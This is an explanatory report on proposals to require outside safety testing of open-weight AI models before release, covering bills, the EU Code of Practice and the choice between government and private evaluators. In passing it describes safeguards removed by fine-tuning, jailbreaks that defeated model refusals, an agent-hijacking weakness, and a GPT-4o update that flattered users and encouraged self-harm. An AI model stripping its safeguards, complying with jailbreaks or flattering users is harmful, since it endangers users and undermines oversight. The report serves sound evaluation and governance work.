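# Mandatory third-party evaluation of open-weight AI models before release

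## What is an open-weight model, and why test it before release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Mandatory third-party evaluation would require the developer to let an outside body test the model before the weights are released. Proposals for outside assessment of AI multiplied in 2026. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, describes approaches ranging from private audits of particular uses to government approval before release.

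### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Training produces a set of files. If the developer posts these files for download, the model is open-weight, like Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only through the developer's own service, and their files stay private. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the models but can't rebuild them.

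Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adjust its weights for a new task. It costs far less than training from scratch. Small companies and universities use it to adapt published models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo behaviour that the developer deliberately built into the model.

Much of that behaviour consists of safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening programs. The only safeguards left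 are then the ones in the weights.

A test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do if it did not refuse. CyberGym, for example, tests how well a model finds known security flaws in software. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on it in August 2026, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a score does not settle whether a model is too dangerous to release, because repairing software takes the same skill as breaking into it. Someone has to decide how much of that skill is too much and what to compare the model with.

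### What publication changes

No one can recall a model once its weights are published. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find the files elsewhere.

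Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and that Anthropic switched the model off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with one additional filter to block a technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* adds that CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed the safeguards first. Anthropic could not have suspended, repaired or restored the model this way if other people had already downloaded its weights.

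The developer also can't see how people use a model once they run it on their own computers. A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse, close accounts, and fix a flaw for everyone at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a better version, but users decide whether to install it, and a malicious user has good reason to keep the old one. Products that honest businesses built on the flawed version also keep the flaw until those businesses update them.

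Users can also train the safeguards away. Researchers have reversed protective training by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for anyone to download, so ordinary users need not do the retraining themselves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself. It adds that few people have the computing power and expertise to run and retrain the very largest models, so well-resourced actors would have to remove the safeguards from those models first.

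The developer's last chance to control who gets the model therefore comes before publication. Z.ai acted on that reasoning when it announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. It gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and acknowledged that it would have no control over use or modification after release. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for such a delay. Z.ai chose the testers, set the length of the delay, and judged the results itself. A legal duty would take some or all of those decisions away from the developer.

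### Testing, auditing and certifying

Legislators and companies use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, and a law that requires one may in practice deliver another. Here, evaluating a model means running it and measuring what it can do and what it refuses to do. Auditing a developer means examining the company, including its records, its security, how it makes decisions and whether its public statements are true. Certifying a model or a company means declaring that it meets a set standard, based on whatever evidence the scheme accepts.

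Terms vary even among specialists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for measuring either models or the organisations that run them. They want auditors to look at the whole company, because they argue that harm can come from stolen weights or from systems a company uses only internally. That argument is strong for closed models, which are their subject, and they state that only part of their framework applies to open weights. Much of what an auditor would inspect at a closed developer, such as its monitoring of customers, does not apply to a model that strangers run on their own machines. A few checks still matter, including what the developer filtered out of the training data and whether the files it publishes are the ones the evaluator tested.

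The difference matters when drafting a law, because an evaluator could satisfy a statute that asks for an "independent audit" by reading documents, without ever running the model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes the same distinction by contrasting a car's crash test with an audit of a company's paperwork. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs). As Fathom describes the scheme, government sets the outcomes that models must meet, licensed private bodies compete to check them, and developers opt in to gain a trusted mark and legal clarity. This is voluntary certification based on evaluation, so a mandate would have to remove the opt-in. Even a mandatory duty can have little effect if the law is drafted too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been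 too small to change what employers did.

### The steps of a mandated evaluation

No single procedure exists, but most of the proposals imply roughly the same sequence. First, the developer tells an authority that it intends to publish a particular checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the weights. The law has to specify which models this duty covers and how far in advance developers must give notice. Tse and colleagues would require the heaviest testing and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and a light check for one well behind. This kind of trigger follows the danger more closely than one based on training cost, but it is circular because someone must test the model to determine whether the law requires testing.

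The developer then gives the evaluator access. It might hand over a full copy of the weights or let the evaluator work on the developer's own machines. Tse and colleagues consider full access to the weights and internal workings necessary because the evaluator has to try the changes that a later user could make. But every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, and a leak at this stage would in effect release the model before the evaluation was complete. In the US, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists among its unresolved questions whether a testing body could demand access or would depend on the lab's voluntary cooperation.

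How to interpret test results depends on whether the evaluator tests the model as the developer supplies it or first fine-tunes it as an attacker would, and on the baseline used for comparison. Many specialists favour measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. By that measure, a model that can help an amateur write malicious software adds little risk if ten others already do so equally well, but a lot if it is the first.

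The evaluator reports the findings and can also state whether the model passes, if a standard was set in advance. Brundage and colleagues would give the developer a formal chance to correct factual errors, while protecting the conclusions from pressure.

Proposals differ on who decides whether to release a model after it has been evaluated. The least intrusive scheme leaves the decision to the developer, who only has to receive the report. Fathom places OpenAI's proposal near that end, with an advisory role for government. Another proposal would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction, and Anthropic's would let government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted access, and a red zone in which the developer suspends publication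 until a new evaluation.

The last step is to publish the findings and, if the decision allows, the weights. A full report helps other researchers check the work, but it may also help attackers find weaknesses, so the law must specify what is made public and what only the regulator sees. It must also be clear whether the results still apply if the developer alters the model after the tests.

The decision step determines what kind of law this is. If a developer may not publish until an evaluator or regulator has cleared the model, the duty to be tested works as a licence, whatever the statute calls it, because publishing without permission is unlawful. An overworked evaluator can then stop a release by doing nothing. If the developer may publish once a fixed period has passed, the duty is closer to a notification rule, and the state has to act within that period to stop the release. With a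 closed model, government can avoid choosing between these rules by intervening later, as it did with Fable 5. Once open weights are published, an order can reach the developer and perhaps the hosting sites, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who wants the test to have force is therefore pushed towards a power to bar release in advance.

### The case for and against the duty

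The main argument for requiring evaluation before release is that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is out, whereas holding back a harmless one only delays it by some weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers should not release open-weight models without assessing the risks, including the risk that hostile users remove the protections. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers release a model only if it meets concrete, testable safety criteria. The argument for using outside evaluators is that a developer competing for customers has reasons to interpret its own results generously. There is some evidence that outsiders help. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, found safety problems that developers then fixed. But a fix that works in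 a hosted service may fail once users can retrain the model, so this is stronger evidence that outside testing can find problems than that developers can fix them in open-weight models. The case for mandatory evaluation also depends on tests being good enough to catch the danger, because a weak test would cause the same delay while certifying a dangerous model as safe.

Critics of mandatory testing object to its cost, the loss of what openness provides, and the uncertain risk that any one release adds. Rigorous assessment is expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few outside organisations can do it securely, so a queue is likely. Delays would also affect researchers, who need the weights to study how models work, and customers, who benefit when firms hosting the same published model compete on price. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI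 Models* explains that this competition pushes prices towards the bare cost of computing. Cyber defenders would lose useful tools too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the guardrails of leading US models had blocked its requests. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by Microsoft's count, warns against premature restrictions but concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Critics add that holding back one more model does little for safety if comparable ones are already in circulation. Over a series of releases, however, small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can accumulate into a large one. The argument is also a reason not to bar most models, rather than a reason not to test the few that lead. The letter itself favours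 rigorous evaluation, and the Manhattan Institute proposes that US labs publish models on a schedule, once they pass independent risk tests, in return for antitrust protection. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) objects chiefly to rules that hold open developers responsible for downstream uses they cannot control, whereas pre-release testing takes place while the developer still controls the weights.

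## Does any law or bill require this testing?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. The European Union comes closer, with a voluntary code attached to a binding law. Two proposals in Congress would require a test before release. One is still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the other on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

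Most of these regimes decide which models to cover by counting the arithmetic operations that training took.

| Regime | Status | Developers covered | Does publishing weights count as release? | Does an outsider test the model? | Must the test come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House review framework (August 2026) | Voluntary, unpublished | Frontier developers | US companies' open-weight models reportedly exempt | Government review, on unpublished terms | Not for exempt models |
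| White House accord (September 2026) | Non-binding | Six signatories | Press reports do not mention it | External auditor monitors model safety | No |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Yes in California and New York | No such duty before release | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Under the Code, with exceptions | Under the Code, yes |
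| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 23 | Three tiers, starting above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Assessor reviews the developer's practices | No |
| FRONTIER Act, December revision | Proposed | Frontier developers | Summaries do not specify | By independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Summaries do not specify |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Developers of advanced models | Summaries do not specify | By IVOs | Yes |
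| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Summaries do not specify | By government evaluators | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | By an Energy Department programme | Developer must take part before release |

### The White House framework and accord

The Trump administration has a review process for new frontier models, but Hess (2026) reported in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the process exempts open-weight models made by US companies. The process is officially voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Developers and critics therefore can't check exactly what the exemption covers, such as whether it includes a model that a company first sells as a closed service and later releases with open weights.

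If the report is right, the exemption conflicts with the main argument for testing before release, because among US models the review covers only those the developer can still withdraw. The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on closed developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the administration's current approach is, in effect, to require approval before release.

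In a separate arrangement, President Trump signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on September 29 (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). On December 3 the companies met the White House's AI task force, known as the SI Force, and agreed the first deadlines. Each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By the end of January 2027, each should also have written standards for its internal controls and created an independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord. The controls are meant to monitor "critical areas" that the parties have yet to define (IT之家, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, 2026). The accord is non-binding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026).

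The December 31 deadline applies to some developers of open-weight models, including Meta (Llama 4), OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b), Google (Gemma) and Nvidia (Nemotron). It does not apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, or to US publishers of weights outside the six, such as Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI. The deadline also applies to companies rather than individual releases, and none of the reported terms requires a signatory to wait for the auditor's work before publishing a model. A signatory could hire its auditor on December 31 and publish a new, untested model on January 1.

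Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for stronger measures. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argues that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow and that audits of models must be mandatory and independent.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written account of how it will detect and limit catastrophic risks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, there is an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish these frameworks. That consensus covers what developers disclose and leaves the testing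 largely to them.

California's SB 53 covers the release of open weights because it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none did, it can say so and release the weights the same day.

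California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, including by direct download. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. Its developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found.

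Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, chiefly technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a large open-weight model has the same duty to evaluate it as the developer of a closed model.

The Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before they put it on the market. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations can do the work.

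Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, and Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, refused in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can argue that their own tests are enough. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties. The EU therefore requires evaluation but makes the commitment to use outside evaluators optional, which is still more than any US law provides.

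### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, the best-developed US bill, began in June as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one of its cosponsors was still pressing for a committee to take it up (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

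The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Hashim and colleagues report that the December revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

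The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with open weights more carefully than most. Like SB 53, it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. It excludes sharing a model primarily for evaluation, so a developer could give the weights to a tester without triggering the duties that come with release. Releasing weights can also count as a "substantial modification", in which case a company that had been selling access to a closed model would have to publish a new report when it released the weights.

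A developer's obligations depend on its size. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to publish a transparency report before or at release. The June draft exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue even from this lowest tier of obligations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text removed that exemption, which matters for open weights because a small laboratory or a non-profit can publish a model as easily as Google can.

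The July text defines a large developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. The framework would have to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether a model might exceed its risk thresholds. This is the closest the text comes to requiring outside testing of a model, but it sets no date for the third party's work and does not require the third party to run the model.

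A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to retain an IVO. The bill defines the IVO's assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. The IVO could well test models as part of this review, since it would have access to the developer's systems and would have to state which benchmarks it planned to use when it applied for its government licence. But its duty is to judge the company's practices and report at least every six months.

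Nothing in the July text makes a developer wait for an assessment before publishing a new model's weights. If the IVO reports in January and the developer publishes the weights in February, the next report may not arrive until July, when people have been copying and altering the files for five months. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment after such a release, and the IVO would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer held, but both steps come too late for open weights. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a release by emergency order, but only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and there might be no evidence for that finding without a test beforehand.

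The IVO duty would also take time to start, because the government would first have to write licensing rules and license an IVO that can take on clients. Developers would then have a year to retain one.

### Which open-weight developers the thresholds would catch

The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 model, on which R1 is built, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the FRONTIER threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to about 4.8 × 10²⁴. Meta put its much larger Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but well short of the FRONTIER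 threshold.

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Some of the best-known open-weight releases would have fallen outside the bill, though these models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may be bigger.

Developers fare quite differently under the money tests. Meta had more than $160 billion in revenue in 2024, and Google's parent company had more than twice that, so both pass the revenue test many times over and almost certainly pass the spending test. OpenAI, with roughly $13 billion in revenue in 2025, very probably belongs in the top tier too. Alibaba passes the revenue test, and in 2025 it promised about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. It is arguable how much of that counts toward the spending test, because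 the bill measures spending on developing and securing AI, not on data centres that serve customers. DeepSeek does not publish accounts. Z.ai reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024, less than a hundredth of what the top tier requires.

A developer has to meet both kinds of test. OpenAI would be covered because its leading closed models were almost certainly trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the transparency report and the safety framework apply only to frontier models, and gpt-oss-120b is not one, so OpenAI could be in the strictest tier and still publish that model without a report.

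A financial threshold can miss developers of highly capable models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 at finding software flaws, yet an IVO would probably never review the company. The bill's backers reasonably answer that a start-up can't carry the same burden as Google. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". That argument works better for a standing review of a company's practices, which costs more for a larger company, than for a decision to publish a model, because the danger of a published model depends on its capabilities, however little its developer earns.

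The July text allows the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds by regulation but not to lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Proposals that would put the test first

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on IVOs for the testing. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the current proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

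Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the legal text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, so the act is the only one of the three current proposals with formal support from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

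Neither the sponsors' statement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison says how the SAFE AI Act would treat open weights. In ordinary language, posting a model for anyone to download is external deployment. But the reported exemption in the August framework suggests that officials are willing to exclude such models, so the final text needs to say explicitly whether they are covered, as the FRONTIER Act does.

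The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI models in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy such a model unless they had taken part and handed over what the department asked for, which could include the weights. The bill's definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system. Developers would not have to pass the tests, and the bill leaves Congress to decide later what should follow from a bad result.

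## Should government institutes or private laboratories do the testing?

Among the proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI draft relies on government staff, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private IVOs. Experience in other industries suggests that government should run the tests that draw on weapons secrets, and that private laboratories can do much of the rest, provided the developer neither chooses nor pays them.

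### Four arrangements

A government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI could run every test with its own staff. The developer could instead hire a government-licensed laboratory, which is FRONTIER's approach. Or a regulator could assign each developer a laboratory and pay the laboratory from a fund that all developers contribute to. Anthropic's framework partly resembles this, since Fathom reports that it includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Finally, government could test only whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, and leave laboratories to check everything else, such as whether it encourages self-harm.

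| Arrangement | Expertise | Classified knowledge | Independence from the developer | Exposure to political pressure | Power to compel cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute tests | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks, thinner elsewhere | Yes | High | High | None today without consent, but the state has other levers |
| Developer hires a licensed laboratory | Broad, once a market exists | Rare | Low | Moderate, through licensing | Whatever the statute grants, but the developer may be able to switch laboratories |
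| Regulator assigns and pays the laboratory | Broad, once a market exists | Rare | High | Moderate to high, through licensing and assignment | Whatever the statute grants, and the developer cannot switch |
| Government tests for weapons and cyber risks, laboratories do the rest | Broadest | Yes, where it matters most | High if the regulator assigns the laboratories | High for the government's share | Depends on the statute for both |

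Testers get the power to compel developers from statute, whether they work for a government institute or a private laboratory. CAISI and UK AISI depend on agreements with developers and can't demand a model. A private IVO under FRONTIER would have stronger powers, because a very large developer would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing it access to records, staff or systems. But government has informal leverage that no laboratory can match. For example, export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

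### What evaluators have tested so far

In late 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, ran their first joint pre-release tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. They measured the models' skill in biology, hacking and software development. The British testers also got past most of Sonnet's safeguards with public jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals).

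The institutes have since found flaws that developers had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers more than 30 models and describes jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system the institute tested.

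Most of this work concerned closed models. CAISI's best-known tests of open-weight models came after their release. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own machines. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models in the comparison. CAISI needed nobody's permission for these tests, but the results came too late to affect the decision to release the models.

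METR, a non-profit in California, is the best-known private evaluator. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR put that figure at about two hours and 17 minutes and judged catastrophic harm from the model unlikely. METR doesn't charge companies for evaluations, so it doesn't depend on them for fees. But it evaluated GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. Other private groups specialise, with Apollo Research testing for deception, SecureBio for dangerous biology and Irregular for hacking.

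METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI ran the main tests of what an attacker could make the model do. Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 by giving outside security partners access before publication, though it chose those partners itself. Both sectors therefore have the skills that mandatory testing would require, but few outsiders have used them on open-weight models early enough to affect a release.

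### Weapons secrets and scarce skills

A tester judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon must know which details the builder would otherwise lack. Governments classify many of those details. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a set of risk indicators, which Anthropic used to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. A government can share some knowledge this way, but it will hold back the most sensitive parts. A private laboratory would need staff with security clearances and an agency willing to brief them.

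*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should test advanced AI. It considers how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information auditors see is, and how costly it is to verify a company's claims. On all three grounds, it recommends that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially white-box and grey-box tests, which give the tester full or partial access to the model's internal workings. It recommends leaving two other kinds of work mostly to private firms under public supervision: audits of company governance and security, and black-box tests, in which the tester only sends the model questions and reads the answers.

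When a model's weights are open, more of the testing falls to government institutes. An attacker who downloads the model will have white-box access, so a black-box test would miss much of what the attacker could do. The comparison is limited because case studies can show which arrangements governments chose in similar conditions, but can't isolate what made an arrangement work.

Supporters of private testing argue that it would improve faster because competing firms would invent better methods than a single agency. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". The lack of good tests is a problem, but it affects government and private testers equally. UK AISI has developed and published many of its own testing tools, so invention doesn't require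 a private market.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, by contrast, that with only about five frontier labs, government could test models faster and more independently than a private industry that must first be built from scratch. But many more organisations publish open weights, including universities and start-ups. A single institute would soon have a queue if the law covered all of them, though it might keep up if the law covered only the few models near the frontier.

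The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports competing IVOs but also calls for strong measurement skills inside government. It makes sense for government to have those skills whichever body does the testing, because a regulator with no testers of its own cannot tell whether a laboratory has done good work and would have to trust the firms it licenses.

### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

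The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under state rules, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution on three visits and sent a report to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for the new rules, which ran for two years. The other plants carried on as before. The new system changed several things at once:

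- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff made back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit to measure the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

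Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles). Back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which honest error would be unlikely to produce. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

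Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varies from plant to plant), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

An AI testing laboratory that needs a developer's repeat business has the same financial incentive to report what the developer hopes to hear. The pressure may be greater than it was in Gujarat, because the market has only about five large clients and an evaluator that lost one could lose a fifth of its possible customers. The Foundation for American Innovation expects reputation to discipline IVOs, because no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers might also avoid an IVO known for being strict and choose a more lenient one.

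Back-checks are harder to apply to AI models. A second air sample from the same chimney can be compared directly with the first, but two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A regulator could still have a second team repeat a sample of tests with the same prompts, tools and settings. This would catch invented or careless results, but it would not catch a laboratory that had chosen an easy test.

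Random assignment also works best when any auditor can do any job. A laboratory that specialises in hacking can't judge a model's knowledge of viruses, so the regulator would have to choose at random within each speciality, where there may be only two or three candidates. Because Gujarat tried its changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A law that adopted central payment but left out back-checks might achieve much less.

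### How an IVO would get and keep its licence

FRONTIER would license IVOs but let developers choose among them. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would list the benchmarks and methods the IVO would use and explain how it would keep them up to date, prescribe fixes, and check that developers made them. It would also name any subcontractors and describe the staff's technical qualifications.

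The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was good enough to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines acceptable to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That test requires political as well as technical judgement, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the benefits of publishing the same weights.

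The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that any of these had happened:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change had compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
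- It had broken its other duties under the act.

An IVO could keep its licence after a model it had verified failed, provided it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to record the problems they find. The threat of losing a licence is limited, though, because catastrophes are rare and a poor evaluator could work for years before a failure exposed it. Someone would have to recheck its work in the meantime.

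The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments could serve this purpose, because the July text allows them to be used to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much like a Gujarat back-check. But the bill leaves each check to an official's discretion, while auditors in Gujarat knew that anyone's work might be checked at random. The Commerce Department could strengthen the system by committing to recheck a random share of assessments each year.

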